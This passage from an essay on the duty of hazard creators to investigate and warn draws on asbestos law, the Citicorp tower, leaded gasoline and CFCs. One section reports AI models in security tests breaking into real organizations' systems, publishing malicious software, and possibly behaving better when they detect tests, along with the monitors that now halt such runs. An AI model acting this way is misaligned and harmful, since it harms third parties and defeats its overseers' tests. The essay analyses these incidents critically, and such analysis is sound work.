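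One practical argument for requiring creators to look for hazards is that they could otherwise escape a duty to warn by staying ignorant. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. But bystanders can avoid knowledge too. Doyle might leave his own test kits unused because he would rather not know what is in the well. So the practical argument doesn't explain why Burke's failure to look is worse.

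### Woollard on noticing harm

Woollard argues that people must be alert to harms they would do in a way that they need not be to harms they would merely allow. Her example of carelessness is a driver who backs out of his driveway without considering whether anyone is behind him. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people plan to do something, they must be alert to the harm it could do to others and treat that harm as a reason against the plan.
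2. Nobody can be alert to every foreseeable harm. It would be like trying to list every common English word whose fourth letter is *w*. A person can know all the words and still miss many of them.
3. So people only have to notice the harms that would stand out to a normal person who thought with reasonable care and did not want to hurt anyone.
4. A harm stands out if it would happen if they carried out the plan and would not happen if they didn't. Someone deciding whether to drive to work thinks about the cost of gas in this way.
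5. Harms that people would do have this feature, and harms that they would merely allow usually do not.

Woollard illustrates the last step with a runner on a cliff path. If he will knock an unbraked vehicle over the edge as he passes, whether it falls depends on whether he goes for his run. If the vehicle is already rolling and he could stop it with a rock, canceling the run would not save it, because almost anything else he did would also leave it rolling.

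She claims only that this is the default, since a bystander has no excuse for overlooking a child bleeding beside his path. The argument covers only the side effects of otherwise legitimate plans. She admits that she has not proved step 4, but thinks an experimental psychologist might be able to.

Noticing a harm requires less than investigating one. Burke could not discover a leak under concrete just by thinking carefully, and Woollard's driver can't tell by thinking whether there is a child behind his car. But it ought to stand out to the driver that there might be one and that he hasn't looked. Burke likewise knows that he uses solvent, that pipes wear out, and that he can't see the one under the concrete.

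But if no chemist had ever suspected that the solvent damages the liver, Burke would still be doing harm, but nothing about it would stand out, so he would not have violated Woollard's requirement. That seems right for a man with one workshop. It is less convincing for the company that invented the solvent and sells it by the ton, because what anyone can foresee depends partly on whether someone has run a test. The company can foresee that a new chemical might have unexpected effects on people who drink it, and it can pay for a study to find out.

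The argument also has trouble with hazards that already exist. People will drink the solvent that has escaped whether Abbott opens her workshop this morning or stays in bed, so by the test in step 4 she would merely allow this harm. Woollard's point about difficulty can still help. Nobody can keep checking everything that might be going wrong in the world, but the demand on Abbott is manageable because she only has to check the few things she has built, sold or stored. The demand falls on her and not on a neighbor with time to spare because any victims would be hers. The continuing-risk rule also makes more sense if the reasonable care it requires includes checking.

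### Asbestos makers and the duty to test

American law gives manufacturers a demanding duty to investigate. The best-known case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He and his co-workers knew that asbestos dust was bad for them, but they told one another that it dissolved when it hit the lungs. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, and died before the trial.

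Doctors had been publishing cases of asbestosis since the 1920s. Yet no manufacturer warned insulation workers during Borel's career, and none tested what its products did to them. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with the science and do their own research in proportion to the danger. A manufacturer could not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". Workers had a right to decide for themselves whether to take the risk, which they couldn't do if nobody told them about it. A lung specialist who had never examined an insulation worker had no comparable duty to research the danger.

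The opinion also describes a study that was unlikely to detect the hazard. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis, and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. The researchers cautioned that longer exposure would have produced more disease. When Irving Selikoff and colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in over 90 percent of those with more than forty years' experience. A manufacturer who read only the 1945 conclusion could have cited the study while knowing very little about the hazard.

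Under *Borel*, a seller has to warn only about dangers that reasonable foresight or science could have revealed. In an earlier case against a cigarette maker, *Lartigue v. R J Reynolds Tobacco Company*, the judge similarly told the jury that the company's implied warranty did not cover harms that no human skill or foresight could detect. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), however, New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger, partly because the threat of liability would encourage companies to invest in safety research. The court retreated two years later, and in 1991 the California Supreme Court decided that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn only about risks that were known or knowable. A company can't have had a duty to warn people about harms that it could not have discovered, though there may be good reasons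 to make it pay for them.

*Borel* concerned what sellers knew or should have known when they sold the product. Many courts also require warnings about dangers discovered afterwards. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company had learned that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair the cars that came in but did not warn the owners, and Michigan's highest court decided that it should have. The Third Restatement's volume on products, published in 1998, supports a warning after sale if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them in a way that lets them act, provided the risk justifies the effort. It does not require most sellers to monitor their products constantly, though makers of prescription drugs do have to keep checking for new dangers.

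### The Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for the fifty-nine-story Citicorp tower in Manhattan, which opened in 1977. Its outer columns stand under the middle of each side instead of the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Joe Morgenstern reported what followed in *The New Yorker* in 1995. In June 1978, a student's question led LeMessurier to calculate how the tower would withstand winds that blew diagonally against its corners. New York's building code required engineers to consider only winds that hit a face squarely. He found that diagonal winds would increase the stress in some braces by 40 percent. That spring he had learned that the builders, with his firm's approval, had bolted the joints in the braces instead of welding them as he had intended. He eventually estimated that a storm of a kind expected once every sixteen years could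 bring the tower down if a power failure disabled the machine that steadied it.

Following the code would have been a weak defense for LeMessurier. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 ruling that faulted a tugboat for carrying no working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but the court reasoned that they should have because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could save. LeMessurier needed only a pencil to check his figures. He then asked a wind-tunnel expert in Canada to test them, and they were worse than he had thought.

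He considered saying nothing, but within about ten days he had told lawyers, his insurers, the architect, Citicorp's executives and the city's building officials. Welders strengthened the joints at night from August into the fall, forecasters watched for storms, and the city and the Red Cross planned an evacuation. But he and Citicorp did not tell the people who worked in the tower or lived around it. Citicorp's public statement suggested only that the work would prepare the building for slightly stronger winds, and a newspaper strike soon stopped most reporters from asking more. In early September, a hurricane headed towards New York before turning out to sea.

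Telling Citicorp and the city counts as a warning, because they could protect the people at risk. Defenders of the secrecy can add that a public announcement might have caused a panic, and that officials could still have cleared the area if a storm had come. But thousands of people ran the risk for weeks without being given a choice, and under *Borel* giving people that choice is the reason to warn them. General Motors had also told the people who could make the repair and not the people in danger. Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, objected in 2002 that it was wrong to mislead the public and that the secrecy kept a lesson from other engineers for seventeen years. Both objections seem right. A later reanalysis at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggested that diagonal winds were less dangerous than LeMessurier had thought, but in 1978 he had to act on the calculations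 he had.

A stranger who had made the same calculations would have owed much less. She would have had to call LeMessurier's firm and, if it gave her no good answer, the city, but she would not have had to arrange for welders or plan an evacuation. She would have done nothing wrong by never making the calculations, and she probably would not have known about the bolts.

Diane Hartley, a Princeton student who wrote her thesis on the tower in 1978, came close to being this stranger. She found that diagonal winds produced higher stresses and asked LeMessurier's firm about them, and an engineer there assured her that the building was safe. It is unclear whether hers was the question that reached LeMessurier. As an undergraduate who had raised the problem with the designers and been told the building was safe, she had surely done enough. The firm needed to do more, because the tower was its own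 work and it had the drawings and the record of the bolts.

### How Anthropic found its break-ins

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests, the earliest in April. In these tests, a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on fifteen real systems. A third model scanned about nine thousand targets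 and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review on July 23, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the end of July 24. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. Neither of the two affected organizations it initially reached had noticed anything.

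Anthropic deserves credit for looking so soon after a rival's embarrassment, and for disclosing break-ins that nobody else had detected. But the speed of the search also counts against the company. It went through 141,006 test runs and found the incidents within two days, so it could have found the April ones months earlier with little effort. It acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran, or read the records more thoroughly. Under *Borel*, a manufacturer could not have trusted, without checking, that its supplier had disconnected the machines.

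In a letter to Anthropic on September 2, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. He also complained that it had not said whether it could now confirm that there were only three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which appeared a week later, described a fourth, a break-in in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search the records and had missed some of them. Anthropic came across these in August while it was gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious. METR therefore helped Anthropic find the missed records before starting to investigate, because Anthropic had to assemble the evidence.

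Those who test other people's models can create hazards too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that it had made an initial scan of its own tests and had no evidence of agents hacking anyone. METR chooses to run the models, even though it did not build them, so it had the same reason as Anthropic to check.

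### Hazards that tests cannot measure

Anthropic had audited its models before release, but the audits did not reveal behavior this bad. Anthropic explained that the audits had not adequately reproduced the conditions of the incidents, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably reveal every failure in advance. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions much less often, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment therefore does not show what they would do on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

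More data doesn't always settle such questions. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to combine it.

A lack of accidents is also weak evidence if people would not have noticed one. In a March review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage human work, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew about the January break-in. The break-in involved an earlier version running without its usual safeguards, so it does not refute METR's conclusion. But a few weeks of public use, like the shipyard study of 1945, could reveal only harms that appear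 quickly.

If a developer cannot measure a hazard, it should at least say so, and not present a clean test as evidence of safety when the test would probably have come out clean even if the hazard were present. It also owes precautions that work however great the danger is. If Abbott could not inspect the underside of her tank, she could put a tray beneath it. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

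Some hazards may be impossible to measure or contain. A bystander may usually walk away from such a hazard, but its creator can also decide not to create it, or to stop. A rule against all unmeasured hazards would forbid nearly everything, because nobody can rule out every possible harm. *Borel* suggests a reasonable limit, since it calls for research in proportion to the danger and excuses sellers from warning about what nobody could have discovered. A developer that has itself named the danger can't use that excuse. Anthropic has written that future models may recognize tests and behave better during them, and that misalignment in more capable systems could do more extreme harm. It might reply that less careful competitors would carry on if it stopped. That could be a reason to keep building, but not to keep quiet about which dangers its tests can't detect.

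## Leaded gasoline and ozone depletion: producers and outside discoverers

Abbott created a leak and also knew about it, so we can't tell from her case how much each fact matters on its own. The histories of leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, help separate the two. The makers of leaded gasoline put a well-known poison into the air and held much of the evidence on how much reached people. The makers of CFCs released gases that nearly everyone thought were harmless until 1974, when two chemists who had no part in making them worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) discovered the lead additive in 1921, and Midgley helped invent CFC refrigerants in 1928. The chemical company DuPont manufactured both products.

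### Lead: warnings before the first sale

An engine gets more work out of gasoline if it compresses the fuel and air harder before the spark, but in the 1920s this made ordinary gasoline burn too fast, and the engine "knocked". Midgley's team found that about 3 cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead in a gallon would stop the knock. The lead left the exhaust pipe as fine dust. That amount of tetraethyl lead cost about a penny, and in 1923 Midgley estimated that the additive could earn some $36 million a year, as the historian William Kovarik reports in *Ethyl* (2005).

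Doctors had known for centuries that lead poisons people, and several scientists told GM so privately. One of them, according to Kovarik, was the chemist Charles Kraus, who had long experience with tetraethyl lead and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". It had killed one of his dissertation examiners. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), an archival history of the controversy, describe a letter of October 1922 in which the federal chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The head of the responsible division objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous, and he suggested asking the industry for data.

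In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether it had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

The companies and the Public Health Service therefore knew that lead was poisonous and that the companies had not measured how much of it people would breathe. The companies had the stronger duty to find out, because the dust would come from their product.

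GM agreed to pay for a study by the US Bureau of Mines, whose name would give the results more authority than an in-house study. The companies involved gained more control over the study as it went on. At first the Bureau had to stay silent while the study was under way, and its staff avoided the word "lead" in letters in case a newspaper got hold of one. By June 1924 GM could comment on manuscripts before publication. In July a GM research director told the American Medical Association that the study would show no danger from exhaust. By August the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up in partnership with DuPont, wanted the right to approve manuscripts, and the Bureau agreed. A company with such a veto can release favorable findings early and hold back unfavorable ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so.

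### The deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, lead vapor in a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, killed five workers within a week. Rosner and Markowitz report that another 35 of the plant's 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Kovarik gives seven deaths and 33 hospitalized, and both histories also include deaths at a GM site in Dayton, Ohio, and a DuPont plant in southern New Jersey. The totals differ partly because DuPont made it hard to get news about its plant. A local editor told the *New York Times* that he had to rely on the workers for whatever he printed.

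The father of one of the dead said that company doctors had assured his son the work would not hurt him. New Jersey's labor commissioner said that nobody had told him the men were in danger. But according to a confidential 1936 DuPont history, which Kovarik found in antitrust case records, all three companies already understood how hazardous the substance was. DuPont engineers had visited Bayway that September and judged its safety precautions "grossly inadequate".

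Midgley met the press on October 30. He poured the fluid over his hands, sniffed the bottle and blamed the men for ignoring instructions. Rosner and Markowitz point out that a year earlier he had taken a long break in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. His demonstration was worse than saying nothing, because it gave people who were deciding whether to handle the fluid a reason to think it was safe. The next day the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings, which described the danger to the public as remote. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel anyway.

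### The conference of 1925 and Kehoe's standard of proof

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied poison gas during the First World War, had already refused to study the additive for GM because he wanted more freedom than the company offered. In February, Henderson (1925) urged Cumming to appoint an investigating commission as soon as possible. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave in April, in which he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

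Cumming called a conference in Washington for May 20. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records the speeches at length. Cumming opened by explaining that no federal law let him stop the sale of a poisonous fuel. His agency's duty was to investigate and tell the public what it found.

Henderson estimated that a man on a busy New York street would inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One authority thought that a milligram a day would almost certainly poison him. Henderson's estimate was too high. It implied more than 100 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air, while a federal survey of three cities in the early 1960s found up to about 25. He also read out a letter from a West Virginia man who had filled bottles with the concentrated fluid, and had it on his arms up to the elbows several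 times, before he learned that it was dangerous. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading specialist in industrial poisons, said that an employer might control lead inside a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation and its owners, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked what the companies' duty was. He thought it would be a blunder to give it up merely out of fear, and he invited the Surgeon General to weigh the facts for them. Henderson replied that this made the question sound new. He said the company had written to him and other toxicologists in March 1922 about an investigation, they had agreed on condition that they could work freely, and the company had dropped the matter. Another company representative answered that the company had gone to the Bureau of Mines and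 Columbia University instead.

Robert Kehoe set out the standard of proof that would protect leaded gasoline for the next forty years. The conference listed him under his medical college in Cincinnati, but he was working for Ethyl. He said the company would stop distributing the fuel "from that moment" if anyone presented facts showing that it was an actual danger to the public, but that opinions were no reason to throw away something so useful. Joseph Aub, a Harvard specialist in lead, wanted the opposite rule. He calculated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year if all the country's gasoline contained the additive, so he thought someone should first prove that this was not poisonous.

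Kehoe's rule had some appeal, but for a slow poison it had a worse flaw than Aub's, because following it meant exposing the country to learn whether exposure was safe. Its appeal was that health officers in several cities had looked for sick filling-station workers after two years of sales and found none, while Aub's rule is impossible to satisfy if taken literally, since no number of healthy drivers can prove that a substance harms nobody. But David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, pointed out that most people harmed by lead have only vague complaints, such as anemia or stomach trouble. Henderson guessed that 999 ordinary doctors in a thousand would miss a mild case. Edsall thought that only careful observation of a very large number of people, living where the fuel was in general use, could show how serious the hazard was.

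Hamilton suggested avoiding this dispute by looking for a substitute. During the war, she said, British chemists had found one for a toxic varnish on fighter planes after only twelve deaths. If a substitute exists, people give up much less by waiting for better evidence. Midgley had told chemists that April that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kovarik shows from company papers that Midgley and his colleagues knew of others, including alcohol and benzene, and that a few months after the conference Howard described benzene blends as equal or superior to leaded fuel in preventing knock. Both alternatives had drawbacks. Alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, and benzene later turned out to cause leukemia. But the public could not weigh these drawbacks while the companies denied that there was a choice.

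### What the committee could not detect

Ethyl had suspended sales before the conference met and did not resume them while a committee of experts examined 252 men in Ohio. The men included drivers and garage workers who used leaded fuel, others who used ordinary fuel, and 61 who worked in factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer and wider use might produce chronic disease that its brief study could not reveal, and urged Congress to pay for further research.

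Congress never funded the work, and Kehoe continued it at the industry's expense. In 1928 he reported that he had found no evidence of a hazard. According to Kovarik, Kehoe held that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, that it did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. Kehoe put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline* adds that the industry paid for most research on lead and health and relied on the scientists it paid to explain the results.

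Some of those who had doubts in 1925 kept them private. Frederick Flinn, who studied the fuel at Columbia for Ethyl, wrote to a federal official that he was convinced there was some hazard, and asked him to keep this confidential. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete safety". Because it was unsigned, readers could not know that its author was also a consultant to Ethyl. Since both men looked like independent experts, their silence about the hazard, or about who was paying them, did more damage.

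### Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had used lead isotopes to date the Earth. Modern lead kept contaminating his samples, so he learned to measure tiny amounts with very little contamination. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, published in September 1965, he argued that the lead in ordinary Americans came mostly from industry.

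Nobody could sample the blood of people who lived before mining, so Patterson estimated how much lead would have reached them naturally. Living things take up some metals and exclude others as food passes from soil to plants to animals, so he based his estimate on the known abundances of related metals, such as calcium and barium. Caltech's *Lead – Dangerous Pollution* (1965) reports that a modern American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead and absorbed it at about 30 times the natural rate. City air alone supplied 10 micrograms a day, compared with a natural 0.004. Isotopes helped to identify the source, because those in lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow high on Mount Lassen matched, while those in lead that had settled on the ocean floor in prehistoric times were different.

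By 1925, Kehoe had found lead in the excretions of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded gasoline. Edsall thought Kehoe must have made a technical error, and Aub reported finding no lead in normal people. In *Lead Pollution*, a later essay, Patterson accepted that Kehoe, whose methods were more sensitive, had been right about the lead. Kehoe's mistake was to treat typical people as unpolluted. He compared exposed people with a control group that had also been taking in lead from paint, pipes, food and, later, the air.

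Patterson had shown much less about harm. The average American had about 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, the natural level was probably below 0.01, and doctors usually diagnosed poisoning at about 0.8. He concluded that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He had not examined any of them for damage, but he had removed the reason for presuming that they were fine.

Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson woefully ignorant, but advised the journal to print the paper so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, according to Kovarik, and members of a Caltech board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Patterson found other support and went on to measure lead in polar ice.

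### Needleman's teeth and the end of leaded gasoline

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied evidence of the harm. Blood tests can miss past exposure because lead stays in the blood for only weeks, but lead accumulates in teeth. Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth shed by first- and second-graders in two Massachusetts towns. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. In a 1979 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the team compared 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. None of 39 other variables, such as the parents' education, could explain the difference. Teachers who did not know the lead levels also rated 2,146 children on behavior such as distractibility, and the ratings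 worsened steadily as lead levels rose.

A study like this cannot rule out every other cause, but later studies made the result much harder to dismiss. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven studies and found that IQ fell fastest with rising blood lead at the lowest levels, the reverse of what Kehoe's threshold would predict.

Needleman had to defend the work for more than a decade. In 1982, a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, but advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. Kovarik reports that a further inquiry in 1991 began in the offices of a law firm that represented Ethyl. That inquiry also ended in Needleman's favor. In *The Case of Deborah Rice*, Needleman (2008) warned other researchers to expect such treatment if they found that a product worth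 billions endangered the public.

By 1979, however, the United States was already removing lead from gasoline. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet the pollution limits that followed the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to cut lead to protect health. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule because the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The judges had in effect rejected Kehoe's standard three years before Needleman's paper appeared. The average blood lead level of children under six was then 16.5 micrograms per deciliter, and by 1996 it had fallen to 3.6.

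Other countries took much longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths to the additive and concludes that no level of lead is safe.

### CFCs: a hazard that outsiders discovered

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could kill people if they leaked. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the new CFC refrigerant in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right about this, unlike his earlier claims that leaded gasoline was safe. DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

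In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs over the Atlantic with an instrument he had invented. He wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". DuPont had already invited other producers to help pay for research into what became of CFCs after their release. The company was therefore doing some of what the creator of a possible hazard should do to investigate it, but nobody there seems to have thought of ozone.

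Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, did. Their paper in *Nature* in June 1974 argued as follows:

1. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain, so they last for roughly 40 to 150 years.
2. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
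4. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine is now free to repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would put nearly everyone at risk. CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they were chemically stable, but that stability also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

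Until that summer, the producers were in roughly the same position as Burke before the inspector found his pipe. They had created the hazard without knowing it. The theory then gave them a serious warning. They could not recall the gas already in the air and could only help people understand it, but they were still selling more.

### DuPont's promise

DuPont told Congress in late 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible scientific evidence showed that they threatened health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements the next year. The promise resembled Kehoe's 1925 statement on Ethyl's behalf and had the same weakness, because each company decided for itself what evidence was credible.

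The CFC industry's joint research program paid university scientists who generally published what they found, without a veto like Ethyl's. Producers also supplied the production figures that outsiders needed for their models. But the industry opposed regulation throughout. Aerosol companies sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who ridiculed the theory, and in 1980 producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against new limits. A trade magazine raised the possibility that the Soviet secret service was behind the campaign against spray cans. Rowland later recalled that chemistry departments seldom invited him to lecture for about a decade.

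DuPont's caution looked defensible for a time. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. By then, DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Their team had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since 1957. The average for October, early in the Antarctic spring, had fallen from about 300 units to about 200 by 1984. They suspected chlorine from CFCs, but their measurements could not prove it. Research flights in August and September 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's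 cycle, where ozone was disappearing. On September 16, before the full results were in, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

In early 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, answered on March 4 that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists organized by NASA, reported that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over much of the populated Northern Hemisphere since 1969. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

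DuPont said it changed its position because the science had changed, and the dates support this. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel and could explain the findings to its executives. If the company had already been planning to stop making CFCs, it is hard to see why Heckert sent a letter that embarrassed him within three weeks. But the case against CFCs had been strong since the flights of the previous September, and serious for much longer. The new evidence therefore explains why DuPont acted when it did better than it explains why the decision took fourteen years.

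Regulation explains more of the delay. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. The Montreal Protocol created that market. It did not ban CFCs completely, but DuPont could expect governments to tighten its limits.

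A more cynical account is that DuPont wanted the rules because it expected to profit from them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that international limits suited a company well placed to sell the replacements. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, at modest margins. These incentives help to explain why the company supported a treaty in 1986 after fighting American rules, since limits in one country would have sent customers to European rivals. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubted the popular claim that DuPont already had substitutes ready, and the company's earlier retreat from research also counts against that claim.

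DuPont probably kept its promise for all of these reasons. The treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes meant that keeping it would cost the company little, and the panel's report would have made breaking it embarrassing. DuPont's duty to stop did not depend on its motives, but people who relied on the promise alone would have waited until other governments and scientists had done most of the work. The substitutes also created a new hazard, since many are powerful greenhouse gases.

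### Who knew, and who spoke

| Date | Who had created the hazard | Who knew | Who spoke | Cost to those who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | GM had found the additive but had not yet sold it | GM, DuPont and federal scientists knew that lead was poisonous; nobody had measured the public's dose | Clark, Kraus and others, privately | None known |
| 1924 | GM, DuPont and Standard Oil | The companies knew of earlier deaths and of poor precautions at Bayway | A county medical examiner, reporters, Henderson | Little known |
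| 1925 | The same companies, through Ethyl | Specialists understood slow lead poisoning; Ethyl held much of the data on exposure | Hamilton, Henderson, Edsall and Aub | Little known; Flinn kept his doubts private |
| 1965 | Makers of the additive and refiners | Patterson knew that typical lead levels were not natural | Patterson | Research funding, and nearly his job |
| 1974 | CFC producers, without knowing it | Molina and Rowland | Molina and Rowland | Ridicule, and few invitations for Rowland |
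| 1979 | Makers of the additive and refiners | Needleman's team had evidence of harm below Kehoe's threshold | Needleman | Two investigations, both of which cleared him |
| 1985 | CFC producers, who now knew the theory | The British Antarctic team knew of the ozone loss but not for certain its cause | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin | None known |
| 1987 | The same producers | Scientists were confirming the role of chlorine | Scientists and governments | None known |
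| 1988 | The same producers | Scientists, governments and producers | The Ozone Trends Panel, then DuPont | DuPont gave up about 2 percent of its revenue |

The table cannot show how often outsiders who raise an alarm are right. People remember leaded gasoline and CFCs because the hazards were real, and few historians write about warnings that proved wrong. The two cases are also not independent, since they share an inventor and a major producer. The creators in both cases had money at stake, so their conduct does not show how a creator with no financial stake would behave.

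The comparison is more useful for asking what a company could still hide by staying silent. Patterson could collect snow, Needleman could collect teeth, and Lovelock could sample air at sea, all without a company's permission. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission. Even so, nobody effectively challenged Kehoe's account of normal lead levels for forty years. Ethyl and its owners could have told the public a great deal in 1925, including the earlier deaths, the terms of the Bureau of Mines contract and the other fuels they had tested. DuPont had much less to reveal about ozone in 1974, because Molina and Rowland had already published the warning. Its remaining duties came almost entirely from having made the gas. They were to help measure the damage, look seriously for substitutes and stop adding to the harm.

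## Which contributors to frontier AI count as creators

DuPont made CFCs, but other people released most of them. Aerosol companies put them in cans, and customers sprayed them. Even so, hardly anyone doubts that DuPont was a creator of the hazard.

A frontier AI model has more contributors, who do very different things. A company trains the model on chips that another company designed, often in a rented data center, with investors' money and methods that researchers published years earlier. Other companies modify the model, test it or sell products built on it. If all of them are creators, they all owe what Abbott owes, including the employee who ordered the cables. But if only the company that trained the model counts, everyone else can say that they merely knew about the danger.

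Who counts as a creator depends partly on the hazard. A developer that builds a model capable of breaking into computers has created that hazard. If a hospital lets an unreliable model set drug doses, the hospital has created most of the hazard, even though it did not help build the model.

### Five tests for being a creator

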